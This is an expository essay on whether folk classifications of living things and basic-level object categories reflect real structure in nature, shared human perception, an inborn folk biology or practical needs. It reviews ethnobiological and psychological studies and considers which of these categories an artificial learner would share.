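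The reply succeeds against the claim that selection generally hides the world from us, but it doesn't show that selection reveals everything. A perceiver loses nothing by treating two states of the world as the same if they call for the same action under every need it has. A perceiver with more needs can treat fewer states as the same, but a difference that affects none of its needs stays invisible. Humans have many needs, but they are all the needs of one kind of body, of roughly one size, in places where people can live. A need also doesn't guarantee a matching category. Bacteria killed enormous numbers of our ancestors, but people couldn't sort them into kinds before they had microscopes.

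### General and local structure

Selection can fit a mind to regularities that hold almost everywhere, or to those that matter only at human size, in human habitats and for human survival. Shepard's example of the body clock involves both kinds. Animals raised without any cycle of light or temperature still kept to a rhythm of about 24 hours. The Earth's steady rotation follows from the conservation of angular momentum, which holds throughout the universe, but the 24-hour day is particular to Earth. A learner on Jupiter would also find that days have a regular length, but of about ten hours.

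We can't tell from human agreement alone which kind of regularity lies behind a category, because all people share one evolutionary history. Evidence from other species helps somewhat: pigeons generalise along the same curve as people, and Shepard notes that birds and bees, like us, appear to have three-dimensional colour vision. But these animals live under the same sun as us and also need to eat. The inborn folk biology that the anthropologist Scott Atran has proposed might fit living things in general, or only those large enough for people to see and useful enough to name.

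An artificial learner inherits none of these adaptations. It will form a category independently only if it encounters the same regularity and gains something by representing it. Both conditions are likely to hold for solid objects if the learner has to predict what happens in a room. Theorems on general-purpose agents extend the many-needs argument to artificial systems, but an artificial system's goals need not include any human ones. Chocolate is food for people and poison for dogs, and a machine that doesn't eat has no reason to form either category unless it has to predict the behaviour or health of an animal that does.

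## Do folk names for plants and animals follow breaks in nature?

Biologists can compare a people's names for plants and animals with differences in anatomy, breeding and DNA. There is no similar standard for chairs or promises, so living things offer one of the best tests of whether human categories follow breaks in nature.

Anthropologists have compared scientific species with the folk taxonomies of many languages, which are the systems ordinary speakers use to name and group living things. The two often match closely, especially for birds. Some of this match could come from shared eyesight, because biologists also see with human eyes and, for most of the history of their science, classified organisms largely by appearance.

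### Ranks and gaps

The anthropologist Brent Berlin worked with speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, and argued that folk taxonomies everywhere have the same few ranks. Hunn and Brown (2011), in *Linguistic Ethnobiology*, give English examples, from which one can follow a single plant down through the ranks:

| Rank | Example | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Unique beginner | plant | often has no name |
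| Life-form | tree | usually fewer than ten in a language |
| Generic | oak | several hundred; usually a single word |
| Specific | live oak | small sets; usually two words |
| Variety | coast live oak | rare; mostly prized crops |

Berlin also allowed for an intermediate rank between life-form and generic, such as "evergreen", whose members often share no everyday name.

Folk classification is built on folk generics, the everyday, species-like groups such as oaks and robins. Children learn these names first, and adults recognise the organisms at a glance. The lower ranks depend more on how people live. In Brown's comparison of 36 languages, two-part names such as "white oak" made up 35 per cent of plant names among farmers but 3.6 per cent among non-farmers.

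Berlin (1992), in *Ethnobiological Classification*, explained the regularities by people's largely unconscious appreciation of natural affinities between organisms. On this view, folk names follow gaps that already exist in nature.

Hunn (1976), in *Toward a Perceptual Model of Folk Biological Classification*, described how people might find the gaps. Some categories are defined by a rule, such as "red ball" for anything that is both red and spherical. But a raccoon's many features occur together, so after seeing a few examples people recognise "raccoonness" as if it were a single feature, without using such a rule. This works only if many features change together from one group of animals to the next, with few animals in between.

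Soil has no such gaps. In *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, Boster notes that six yes-or-no features that vary independently produce 64 combinations. A language would need 64 words to name every combination, but only 12 to name the two values of each feature. The texture and colour of soil vary independently and by slight degrees, so naming every kind would be impractical. The K'ekchi Maya maize farmers with whom Boster worked divided soils mainly into good earth and bad earth. Soil matters enormously to farmers, so usefulness alone doesn't produce hundreds of named kinds. Animal features, by contrast, occur together. An animal with feathers almost certainly has a bill and two legs, and most other combinations don't exist.

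### Counting the matches

Berlin and his colleagues Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven at first concluded that Tzeltal plant categories did not correspond to species in any predictable way. In 1966 they compared 200 Tzeltal categories that had no further subdivisions with scientific species. According to Boster, 34 per cent of the categories corresponded to exactly one species, 41 per cent lumped two or more species together, and 25 per cent shared a single species with at least one other category.

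Seven years later they saw universal principles in essentially the same data because they had changed the unit of comparison. Under the first method, sweet corn, popcorn and dent corn count as three failures to match the single species *Zea mays*, while under the second, the generic "corn" counts as one success. With generics as the unit, 61 per cent of Tzeltal plant categories matched one species.

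The names gave the researchers an independent reason for this choice, since "corn" is a single word while "sweet corn" adds a word to it. But this rule would wrongly make "dog" a life-form like "tree", because "terrier" and "hound" are also single words. Hunn objected that deciding which categories are generic required an "artful weighting" of linguistic, formal and biological considerations. If biological knowledge helps researchers choose the categories, a match with biology is less impressive.

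The percentages also depend on what researchers count. Suppose a valley has ten species of bird, and the people there have eight names for them. Five names cover one species each, one name covers three species, two names divide a single species between them, and the last species has no name. Five of the eight names (62.5 per cent) match a species exactly. Five of the ten species (50 per cent) have a single name that no other species shares, and nine (90 per cent) have at least one name.

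The best-known counts come from New Guinea. The zoologist Ernst Mayr told the Academy of Achievement that he had collected 137 species of bird in one locality and that the local people had names for 136 of them. They had difficulty only with two nondescript green warblers. Local hunters using Mayr's guns brought him many of the specimens, so his collection probably favoured birds they already knew how to find. Jared Diamond started from the names rather than the species. Hunn and Brown report that 85 per cent of the 110 basic bird names he recorded among the Fore people corresponded perfectly to one local species.

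Hunting may partly explain why people learn birds this well. Mayr's account of his expedition, *A Tenderfoot Explorer in New Guinea*, describes the men of the Arfak Mountains as keen bird hunters on an island with few native mammals. But food can't be the whole explanation. Irving's *Stability in Eskimo Naming of Birds on Cumberland Sound, Baffin Island* reports that inland Alaskan hunters knew every local species, although only a few mattered as food.

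*What's in a Bird's Name?* (Arcilla, Salazar Samecash and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure from the Peruvian Amazon. Working with members of ten Aguaruna communities, the team recorded 427 bird species. Earlier studies had suggested that most of the species present would have their own Aguaruna names, but only 161, or about 38 per cent, did. The survey covered four regions over 16 years, so a single community may not encounter all 427 species. The result is compatible with Diamond's, because the names people use can follow real gaps between species even if most species have no name of their own.

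Over nine months in and around the community of Tenejapa, Hunn paired the Tzeltal names that informants gave animals with his own scientific identifications of the same animals. Only 44 per cent of the generic names matched a single species, largely because many names for insects and other invertebrates cover a whole genus, family or order. These broader names can still follow real breaks in nature, so Hunn devised a measure that gives credit for matching a scientific group of any size. By that measure, agreement rose to 92 per cent.

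Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, illustrate the measure with a name from Anindilyakwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. *Yukwurrijija* covers two kites, the little eagle, and the black falcon, but not the brown falcon. To score the name, a researcher finds the branches of the scientific tree that contain only birds with this name. If one branch holds them all, the name scores zero, a perfect match. In a checklist published in 1974, these birds occupy two branches, so the researcher moves up the tree to where the branches meet, one step above one branch and three steps above the other. The score is the larger number, 3.

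Wilson and Kemp applied the same method to Tlingit, from Alaska, and Zapotec, from Mexico. In each of the three languages, at least 70 per cent of the generic bird names had a perfect score of zero. This is good evidence that folk boundaries usually fall at gaps, but weaker evidence that nature determines which categories people have, because there is a gap at every fork of the evolutionary tree. A language with one name for all owls and a language with a name for each species of owl could both score perfectly. A learner with other interests could also score perfectly while sharing few categories with either language.

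### Boster's bird experiments

People within one community often disagree about the name of a bird, and James Boster, Berlin and John O'Neill used this disagreement as evidence in a 1986 study. They showed bird specimens to Aguaruna and Huambisa people, who speak related Jivaroan languages, and asked them to name each one. For every pair of specimens, the researchers calculated how much the two sets of names overlapped, from zero (no names in common) to one (identical naming). They then compared this overlap with the distance between the two birds in the scientific classification.

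The participants tended to confuse birds that scientists class as close relatives. Their confusions matched the scientific classification less closely for passerines, the songbirds, than for the hawks, toucans, woodpeckers and other birds in the study. Passerines are the largest order of birds and the most recent to diversify. The researchers concluded that folk and scientific systems agree only to the extent that the natural order is clear. The same people, with the same eyes and languages, named both sets of specimens, so differences between the birds must have contributed to the weaker match for passerines.

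But the Jivaroan participants had learned about local birds from one another as well as by observing them. So in 1987 Boster tested American undergraduates who had no formal training in zoology and did not know South American birds. He gave them 15 of the passerine specimens and 15 of the others. He had chosen the two sets to have the same branching pattern in the scientific classification, so that the shape of the tree could not make one set harder than the other.

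The students did a successive pile sort, in which people keep dividing and combining piles until they have built a complete tree with two branches at every fork. A tree of 15 birds has 14 forks, so the method records much finer judgements than a list of names. It also works for people who have no names for the birds.

The students' groupings agreed considerably with those of the Aguaruna, the Huambisa and the scientists. The agreement was again stronger for the non-passerines. The students could not have learned these groupings from Jivaroan tradition or from ornithologists, so agreement about the birds doesn't require cultural transmission.

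However, the experiment can't rule out shared vision or the inborn folk biology that Atran (1998) proposed in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* as explanations. Students, hunters and scientists all judged the birds with human eyes and brains. The students had also seen other birds all their lives, so they had experience to draw on.

The anthropologist Roy D'Andrade then asked whether the groups had noticed the same features. Suppose three people compare a gull, a jay and a cardinal. One sets the gull apart because of its webbed feet, another because of its long beak, and the third because it has no crest. They all group the birds the same way because these features occur together in the birds. If real agreement arose like this, it would mostly reflect which features birds have, and we would learn very little from it about human minds.

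Boster and D'Andrade tested this in *Natural and Human Sources of Cross-Cultural Agreement in Ornithological Classification* (1989), using what they called reverse numerical taxonomy. Numerical taxonomists start from the measured features of organisms and calculate the best classification. Boster and D'Andrade started from the classifications each group had produced and worked back to the features behind them. They used 16 measurements of the specimens' size and colour, and estimated how much weight each group had given to each one.

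The Aguaruna, the Huambisa, the students and the scientists all relied on the same features, using some to tell passerines apart and others for the remaining birds. Boster and D'Andrade concluded that people share a strategy of choosing whichever features are most informative for dividing the birds in front of them.

A machine that looked for informative features might choose similar ones, which favours the structure of the world as an explanation for the agreement between the human groups. But the groups' classifications are also less independent than they seemed, because they all used the same features, and a shared habit of attention could explain part of the agreement.

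### Evidence that does not depend on human sight

DNA sequencing can distinguish most bird species without relying on how they look. A short stretch of DNA usually differs much less between two birds of the same species than between birds of neighbouring species, so biologists can use it as a barcode to identify a bird from a feather. The method can fail for species that separated recently, because they have had little time to accumulate differences.

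Folk names have sometimes marked a gap before scientists noticed it. The Iban people of Borneo have long distinguished two kinds of marang, a fruit tree of the genus *Artocarpus*. According to Wilson and Kemp, Western science made no such distinction until Gardner and colleagues published a genetic study in 2022. Indigenous elders of the Columbia Plateau, in the north-west of the United States, distinguish two roots: *mamīn*, which they prize as food, and *sasamit'a*, which they consider fit only for "groundhogs". The standard regional flora assigned both to a single species, but Hunn and Brown report that laboratory analysis later showed that they are two quite distinct species.

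In both cases, botanists had grouped together plants that local people distinguished, so the matches can't come from botanists and local people seeing plants in the same way. The elders cared which root was good to eat, which shows how a human need can lead people to a real difference. But these cases are striking successes rather than a random sample of folk distinctions, so we can't use them to estimate how often genetic tests would support folk names.

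Wilson and Kemp made a broader comparison. They took every pair of bird species in each of their three languages and recorded whether the two species had the same folk name. They then tried to predict the answer from several kinds of distance between the birds:

- distance in the 1974 checklist, based mainly on visible form and behaviour
- distance in the 2023 edition of the same checklist, which modern genetic methods had influenced
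- distance in a tree of evolutionary relationships
- distance in body form, calculated from 11 measurements such as mass, beak length and tail length.

In all three languages, the 1974 checklist predicted shared names best. The 2023 edition did slightly worse, and the evolutionary tree did worst. Adding body form to the 1974 checklist improved the predictions. For instance, the little eagle and the whistling kite are both called *yukwurrijija*. The model's estimated probability that they share a name was 0.39 with the checklist alone and 0.66 with body form added. A preprint version of *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* covers seven languages, including Tzeltal, and reaches the same conclusion.

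Wilson and Kemp argue that human perception explains both why scientific classification first matched folk classification and why the match later weakened. Linnaeus and his successors had the same senses as everyone else, so they arrived at groups like those of folk taxonomies. As biologists gave more weight to features that nobody can see, their groups resembled the folk ones less. This is some of the most direct evidence for the objection from shared biology, because it shows that part of the agreement between folk and scientific classification came from the senses that all the observers shared as humans.

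But the decline is small. Under Hunn's measure, 68 of the 77 Anindilyakwa generics fit the two checklists equally well, five fit the older one better, and four fit the newer one better. The evidence for a decline comes mainly from the comparison of pairs, which are not independent observations because each bird appears in many pairs.

It is also debatable how human the measure of "perceptual" similarity is. Wilson and Kemp based it on the birds' masses and lengths, leaving out colour, rather than on people's judgements of which birds looked alike. Any machine with a scale and a ruler could record those measurements, and it would also place the little eagle fairly near the whistling kite. An animal's form is as much a part of the world as its ancestry, and the two sometimes suggest different groups. Quails and buttonquails, for example, look alike but are not closely related. A learner that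 sees bodies will tend to group them together, unlike one that reads only DNA, but both would be following real structure.

### Where the gaps fail

Even for birds, scientists disagree about how to define a species. *Species as multifaceted entities* describes a long dispute between ornithologists who define species by reproduction and critics who, since the early 1980s, have argued that such definitions overlook distinct products of evolution. Two researchers using different species lists could therefore calculate different rates of agreement between the same folk names and scientific species.

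Hybrids can fill the gap between two plant species, and people may then name the hybrid itself. For example, the Zapotec name *yag-biaa-nquits*, which Hunn and Brown translate as "white prickly-pear cactus", refers to a domesticated cross between two Mexican species.

Species definitions based on interbreeding don't apply to organisms that reproduce without sex. Many dandelions produce seed without fertilisation, and their lineages can differ so slightly that botanists disagree about how many species to count. Manioc, a root crop, can reproduce sexually, but farmers usually grow it from cuttings, which preserves each variety as a series of copies. The Aguaruna name more than 60 varieties. These may well differ genetically, so the names can follow real breaks, but farmers maintain the breaks by choosing what to replant. A learner with no interest in manioc might treat all the varieties as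 one kind.

People ignore nearly all the evolutionary structure above the generic rank. A tree of 512 generics with two branches at every fork would contain 511 larger groups. Boster notes that folk taxonomies typically name at most ten life-forms, which would leave about 501 of those groups without a life-form name.

The larger groups that people do name often don't match ancestry. In Anindilyakwa, the word *wurrajija* covers birds, bats and most kinds of insect, and there is no word for birds alone. Many languages have a category that Brown calls "wug", from "worm" and "bug", for the small creatures left after people have named the birds, fish and snakes. Scientific groups don't always match human intuition either. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, so an evolutionary group that includes lizards and crocodiles must also include birds.

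Hunn found that many of the unnamed Tzeltal groups between the generic and life-form ranks had no definite boundary. They were chains in which each animal resembled the next, but the animals at the two ends might have little in common. English speakers make a similar chain when they see the orca as a link between dolphins and the great whales. Two people can agree about every resemblance in such a chain and still disagree about where to divide it.

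People can also leave sharp gaps unnamed at lower ranks when the differences matter little to them. Tzeltal speakers call most adult butterflies and moths *pehpen*. They consistently recognise six types and treat the rest as "just butterfly" or describe them by colour or size, so one label such as "blue butterfly" can apply to unrelated species. The remaining species are distinct, but Tzeltal speakers have had little reason to tell them apart.

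## Does an inborn way of thinking about living things explain the agreement?

Boster's American students and the Aguaruna hunters may have grouped birds alike because they inherited the same way of thinking about living things. Atran argues that all people have an inborn mental capacity specifically for thinking about plants and animals, and that it gives every folk taxonomy the same general form, while the content depends on the local species.

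An AI system would not inherit humans' inborn way of thinking about living things, so any agreement that depends on it is a poor guide to how the system would classify them.

### Atran's proposal

According to Atran, the capacity makes people arrange living things in ranks. People think of "oak" and "robin" as groups of the same rank, so they expect both groups to work in similar ways. For instance, they expect oaks to breed with oaks and robins with robins. A rank is more than a level in a hierarchy. Chairs are a kind of furniture and cars are a kind of vehicle, but people don't think of "chair" and "car" as groups of the same rank.

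People also assume that each folk generic has a hidden nature, or essence, that makes its members look and behave as they do. They regard a three-legged albino tiger cub as by nature a striped animal with four legs, whereas nobody thinks a beanbag chair is missing its legs. Evolutionary biologists reject essences, but the assumption is often useful. For example, it leads people to treat a tadpole and a frog as the same animal, although they look different and live in different places.

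Atran suggests that natural selection favoured these habits because our ancestors needed to know how lions behave but had little need to tell individual lions apart. They did need to distinguish between people, since they had to remember who took food without sharing it. The slow branching of species over millions of years made no difference to their survival, so the capacity is suited to the species that live together in one place.

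Atran's argument that the capacity is inborn starts from how little evidence people need to generalise. A child who sees a single picture of an animal will extend its name to every other animal of that kind. He argues that no number of examples can determine how to generalise from them, so the learner must supply the rule. This is true of all learners, as the ugly duckling theorem shows for judgements of similarity. It doesn't follow that the rule is inborn or that it applies only to living things, and Atran treats the second point as a question for experiments.

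### The induction experiments

In *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997) tested how far people generalise a fact about one group of organisms. They questioned 12 Itza' Maya aged 50 to 80 and 21 people aged 17 to 25 who had grown up in Michigan. The Itza' lived in the rainforest of northern Guatemala and knew its plants and animals well.

Each participant answered more than 50 questions. A researcher might say that all black vultures can catch a blood disease called "eta", and then ask whether all other birds can catch it, or only a few, or none. The Americans answered similar questions about invented proteins, enzymes and diseases. Every question started from a group at one rank and asked about a group at a higher rank:

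| Rank | Example for the Itza' | Example for the Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | red-headed black vulture | white-collared bald eagle |
| Specific | black vulture | bald eagle |
| Generic | vulture | eagle |
| Life-form | bird | bird |
| Kingdom | animal | animal |

Earlier research suggested that the two groups would differ. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch had found that American students recognise and name most living things at the level of "tree" or "fish", whereas people in small farming societies do so at the level of "oak" or "trout". If people generalise most confidently within the groups they recognise most easily, the Americans would have been willing to extend a fact about oaks to all trees, and the Itza' would not.

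Both groups became much less confident at the same point, just above the folk generic. They often extended a fact from black vultures to all vultures, but much less often from vultures to all birds. The researchers scored the answers from 3 for "all" to 1 for "none". The boundary just above the generic rank accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the Itza' scores and almost 20 per cent in the American scores. No other boundary between ranks accounted for more than 7 per cent in either group. A companion study by John Coley, Douglas Medin and Atran reported the same sharp drop.

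Atran and his colleagues argue that similarity can't explain this. Under a model that Daniel Osherson and others published in 1990, confidence should fall steadily as the two groups in a question become less alike. A disease of all vultures should therefore seem more likely to affect all birds than a disease of red-headed black vultures alone. But the starting group made no significant difference to the Itza' answers, and very little to the American ones. Confidence depended almost entirely on the group people were asked about.

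The Americans' ignorance of species is central to the argument. On a nature walk in a related study, American students could say only "tree" for 75 per cent of the species they saw. If people based their inferences on what they could see and recognise, these students should have treated trees as the important group. But Americans who usually can't tell a beech from an elm still expect beeches to have a biology of their own. Atran concludes that they didn't learn this assumption from experience. He also concludes that the structure of the world can't explain it, because the gaps between species are about as wide in Michigan as in the rainforest.

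Another possible explanation is the names. In all 18 of the American examples, the name of the specific group contained the name of the generic, as "bald eagle" contains "eagle", but no generic's name contained the name of its life-form. Confidence therefore fell exactly where the two groups in the question stopped sharing a word. Atran accepts that names help people find the important groups, but argues that people can't learn from a name alone what to expect of a group's members. That is reasonable for someone who knows only one such name. Americans, however, know many generics well, including dogs and cats, and could have learned from them that animals with the same basic name usually have similar insides.

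The Americans could also have learned indirectly from people who know more about trees. Atran replies that learning would be unlikely to give the same result in such different societies unless a shared mental mechanism guided it. But the results could also match because proteins and diseases vary more between species than within them in both Michigan and Guatemala.

The American result is also less uniform than it appears from the overall scores. When the researchers counted "some or few" together with "all", the boundary above the generic accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in the American answers, and the boundary between life-forms and kingdoms for 9 per cent. For the Itza', the boundary above the generic still accounted for 36 per cent. So the Americans clearly favoured folk generics when deciding whether a fact applied to a whole group, but not when deciding whether it applied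 to any of its members.

People's beliefs about particular organisms also mattered. The Itza' generalised readily to all fish, probably because they think water carries disease. They also treated specific kinds of tree as more important than specific kinds of other plants, which fits their long tradition of managing the forest.

### Children, experts and patients

The psychologist Susan Carey proposed in 1985 that young children have no separate understanding of biology and, until about the age of ten, make sense of other living things by comparing them with people. In her studies, children in the Boston area extended facts from humans to other animals more readily than from other animals to humans. They even thought bugs were more likely to share a property with humans than with bees. If Carey was right, people acquire the adult understanding of biology through a major change in their concepts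 rather than being born with it.

*Modular and cultural factors in biological understanding* (Atran, 2002) describes a similar test with 98 Yukatek Maya children aged four to seven in rural Mexico. An experimenter showed each child a picture of a person, a dog, a peccary or a bee, said it had something called "andro" inside, and asked which other things had andro too. The children extended the property least often from humans and most often from dogs. In another study, urban children in Boston again reasoned much as Carey had found, but children from the Menominee, a Native American people of Wisconsin, did not. City children may compare everything with humans because humans are the only animals they know well. In Japan, Kayoko Inagaki found that kindergarten children who had raised goldfish were more likely to compare an unfamiliar frog with a goldfish than with a person.

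These results count against Carey's account as a description of all children. But they are also evidence that experience strongly affects how children reason about animals, so they give only limited support to an inborn module.

Atran also tested the belief in essences. Researchers told Yukatek Maya children and adults about a newborn animal raised by another species, such as a calf raised by pigs, and asked which parent it would resemble as an adult. Some questions were about familiar traits, such as mooing. Others were about invented traits, such as whether the animal's heart becomes flatter or rounder when it sleeps, so the children couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. Participants of all ages tended to choose the birth parent for both kinds of trait.

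This is good evidence that children as young as four expect inheritance to determine how an animal develops, but weaker evidence that they are born with that expectation. Four-year-olds in a farming village have seen many young animals grow up to resemble their parents, and any learner that noticed this pattern could extend it to an invented trait.

Adults with different knowledge also reason differently. Suppose one disease affects coyotes and wolves, and another affects coyotes and cows. American students usually say that the second is more likely to affect all mammals, because coyotes and cows are so different. Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, report that the Itza' don't follow this rule and sometimes choose the less varied pair more often than chance. This could have been due to language, schooling or many other differences, so the researchers looked for Americans who shared the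 students' language and education but knew nature well. Park workers, when asked about tree diseases, also chose the less varied pair more often than chance. Knowledge of the organisms therefore seems to be the important difference, although Medin and Atran add that it isn't the only one.

People can group the same animals in several ways. When researchers first asked Itza' participants to put similar animals together, the participants disagreed, and many relied on the animals' uses. One grouped cows with horses but not tapirs, because tapirs don't carry loads, and another grouped cows with tapirs but not horses, because people don't eat horses at festivals. The researchers then asked which animals "go together by nature", and the answers formed a taxonomy like those of other cultures. The Itza' do have such a taxonomy, and in the sixteenth century they classed the newly arrived horse as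 a kind of tapir, its closest native relative. But the researchers chose the question that brought the taxonomy out, so the agreement with other cultures looks more automatic than it was.

Medin and Atran make a more moderate claim than Atran did in his earlier work. They treat folk biology as the joint product of an evolved module, the local plants and animals, and culture. They also say that none of their central claims depends on the module applying only to living things.

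Some evidence for a separate capacity for thinking about living things comes from people with brain damage. Stringer, in *Folkbiology in Endangered Languages*, describes J.B.R., a patient with brain inflammation who couldn't name a camel or a buttercup but could describe a torch or a compass. He tried to eat soap and blankets and drink shampoo. Stringer takes such cases as support for an inborn ability to classify living things.

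Researchers disagree about the cause of these impairments. People distinguish animals mainly by how they look and tools mainly by what they do, so damage to visual knowledge could impair knowledge of living things more, even if the brain had no separate region for them. A separate region in the adult brain also doesn't have to be inborn. A stroke can destroy a person's ability to read without affecting speech, although reading is too recent for humans to have evolved a capacity for it.

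### What the human observer contributes

Some features of folk biology, such as the importance of size, depend on human observers whether or not Atran's module exists. Atran notes that folk generics match scientific species or genera best for conspicuous organisms such as large vertebrates and flowering plants. Among the Itza', 36 of 42 basic mammal names (86 per cent) refer to a single species, about twice the share that Hunn found for Tzeltal names of animals of all sizes. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different peoples, but recognition clearly falls as animals get smaller. People notice fewer of the gaps between beetle species than between deer species, though the gaps are equally real, because humans are large animals that rely on unaided eyes.

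Usefulness also affects how finely people divide a group. In 1982 Hunn criticised his colleagues, and his own earlier work, for treating folk classification as purely intellectual and neglecting its practical value. Atran agrees that people mainly divide a folk generic further if it matters to their culture. The Itza', for example, distinguish red mahogany from white, although the red kind looks no redder. They prefer the red kind for its deeper grain, and they associate red with the east wind that brings rain. But Atran denies that usefulness explains the whole system, since no society classifies plants and animals only by their uses.

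The category "tree" shows the difference between these explanations most clearly. Trees are not a single branch of evolution, since an oak is more closely related to a daisy than to a pine. Yet many unrelated cultures have a word for them. *Letting go of "Natural Kind"* (Ludwig, 2017) contrasts two accounts of why. Atran holds that trees stand out to human observers because they so obviously determine which other plants and animals live in a place. Hunn suggested that people everywhere find trees useful.

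Both accounts involve facts about the world as well as about people. Unrelated plants have evolved tall, woody stems because they compete for sunlight, so a learner that predicts shade, or where birds nest, could benefit from a category of trees without having human eyes or needing firewood. A learner that only predicts genes would do better to group the oak with the daisy. Agreement about trees therefore supports a prediction only about learners that deal with forests at roughly human scale.

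Social life sometimes affects where people draw the boundary of a category. The Kalam people of New Guinea, whose name researchers used to spell Karam, have a word, *yakt*, that covers every bird except the cassowary, a large flightless bird like an ostrich. Its life on the ground and its heavy leg bones, which resemble a person's, could explain why it is left out, but the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer argued in 1967 that it also "enjoys a unique relationship in Karam thought to man". As Ludwig recounts, the Kalam treat killing a cassowary much like killing a person. Hunters must use blunt weapons so as not to shed its blood, and afterwards they enter the same ritually dangerous state as someone who has killed a human, in which they avoid important crops for a month. Killing other birds does not put them in this state.

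A machine that sorted New Guinea's birds by their bodies might also set the cassowary apart, but it would have no reason to predict that a hunter would avoid his crops unless it had learned about Kalam life. Even an exact match with the Kalam category therefore wouldn't mean that the machine had the same concept.

### Agreement without a single natural order

Researchers who have reviewed this evidence tend to credit both the environment and the observer. Medin and Atran cite a 1995 review by the psychologist Barbara Malt for the claim that folk-biological ranks vary little with a culture's theories and beliefs. This stability makes it unlikely that each culture invents its own system of ranks, but either natural gaps between groups of organisms or shared human psychology could produce it.

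Ludwig, in *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification*, criticises what he calls "convergence metaphysics", the argument that different peoples could have arrived at similar categories only by recognising the same objective divisions in nature. He points out that shared mental biases could produce the same agreement, and says Atran's own work helped to undermine the argument. As early as 1981, Atran attributed the agreement to "identical cognitive processing over similar empirical domains", an account in which neither the mind nor the world is sufficient alone.

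Ludwig argues that nature contains many real divisions, which often don't coincide, and that people choose among them according to their interests, so folk categories aren't arbitrary. In San Miguel Tiltepec, a Zapotec village in Mexico, the nearest word to "bird", *vigini*, covers only 109 of the 209 bird species that people there recognise. It leaves out very small birds such as hummingbirds and large ones such as hawks. Other categories bring together birds that are active at night, birds that live mainly on the ground, and birds that are common around houses and fields. These categories don't follow ancestry, but they are based on real facts about where and how the birds live.

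Different ways of classifying the cats of the Americas all separate jaguars from the rest, because jaguars differ from the others in anatomy, behaviour, ecology and genes. A villager who fears jaguars and a biologist who studies their ancestry know different facts about them, but they pick out the same animals. Ludwig borrows the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall's term "categorical bottleneck" for a category like this, which would serve agents with a wide range of aims and abilities. Franklin-Hall defines that range in relation to humans, so the idea does not guarantee that every possible mind would have the category. It does help in choosing between human universals, since those that people reach in many separate ways are the best candidates for a machine to share.

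### Which parts would an AI system share?

The explanations make different predictions about an AI system that has measurements of living things but no human text, labels or inborn biological concepts:

| Source of the human agreement | What the system should share | What it should lack |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks in nature | kinds that differ in many ways at once, such as jaguars | groups whose boundaries depend on who observes them |
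| An inborn capacity | little of what the capacity alone produces | fixed ranks, and a preference for species-like groups it knows little about |
| Practical needs | divisions that also matter for its own tasks | two kinds of mahogany based on beauty and the east wind |
| Names and teaching | nothing that people know only from words | a preference that follows shared names |

A system that predicts one of an animal's traits from another might develop part of the idea of an essence. An animal's genes are a hidden cause of many of its visible traits, so representing a common cause might improve the system's predictions. The system would have no obvious reason to treat that cause as fixed, or to believe that every organism belongs to exactly one kind. It would also have no reason to set humans apart from other animals, as Atran says all cultures do unless Aristotle's ideas have reached them.

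A system trained on human writing could learn the ranks, the names and even the Kalam rules about cassowaries from the text, so its agreement with people would not help decide between these explanations. Researchers could instead put the induction questions, in numerical form, to a system that had learned only from measurements. If it generalised readily up to the level of species or genus and then became much less confident, even for organisms it had rarely encountered, people would not need an inborn module to do the same. If its confidence fell gradually with distance, Atran's explanation would become more plausible, provided that the measurements included traits that differ sharply between species.

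## Why do people name things at the same middle level?

People who see a picture of a kitchen chair usually call it a "chair", not "furniture" or a "kitchen chair". Psychologists call this middle level of generality, at which people most readily name and recognise things, the *basic level*. Folk generics such as "oak" are at a similar level for plants and animals, but the basic level also covers man-made objects, which have no ancestry or DNA for researchers to compare with the names.

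In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that the middle level follows from how features occur together. Things that look like chairs, for example, are usually good to sit on. On this account, basic categories are the broadest ones whose members still have many features in common. If features cluster this way in the objects themselves, an artificial learner that encounters the same objects might prefer the same level. However, only some of the experiments measured the objects, while others measured how people see, move or use language.

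### Rosch's experiments

In the first experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of things such as furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs. Each name went to 20 students, and the researchers kept an attribute if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. The table shows how many attributes members of a category shared. The figures for the middle and narrow levels are averages over several categories, such as chairs, tables and lamps at the middle level of furniture.

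| Example | Broad level | Middle level | Narrow level |
|---|---|---|---|
| furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| vehicle, car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| tree, oak, white oak | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For furniture and vehicles, most of the attributes appear at the middle level. Two more participants described real examples, or pictures of them, and produced almost the same lists, so the result doesn't depend on how people remember words. But some of the listed attributes, such as "comfortable" and "you sit on it" for a chair, depend on a human body, unlike its four legs, which a camera could detect.

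In the second experiment, students described the muscle movements they make when they use each thing, and the researchers counted the movements that at least four of 20 students placed at the same point in the same activity. Furniture as a whole had one such movement. Chairs, tables and lamps averaged 11.7, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs averaged only slightly more, at 12.3. The movements for a chair include turning round, bending the knees and releasing one's weight onto the seat, none of which a robot on wheels makes.

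Comparing outlines comes closest to measuring the objects themselves. The researchers traced photographs of 16 kinds of thing, including cars, shoes and cats, adjusted the outlines to the same size and calculated how much they overlapped. For 15 of the 16, outlines overlapped more within the basic category than with other categories in the same broad group. A computer could repeat this calculation without any information about people. But the researchers left out size, weight and smell, and they showed each object from the front or side because people find those views natural to imagine.

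Human vision matters more in the tests of recognition. When the researchers averaged two outlines from the same basic category, students could name the result 78 per cent of the time. They couldn't recognise the averaged outline of two kinds of furniture as furniture unless one of the original objects was still visible in it. In another experiment, students heard a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. Correct matches took 535 milliseconds for basic names, 591 for broader names and 659 for narrower ones.

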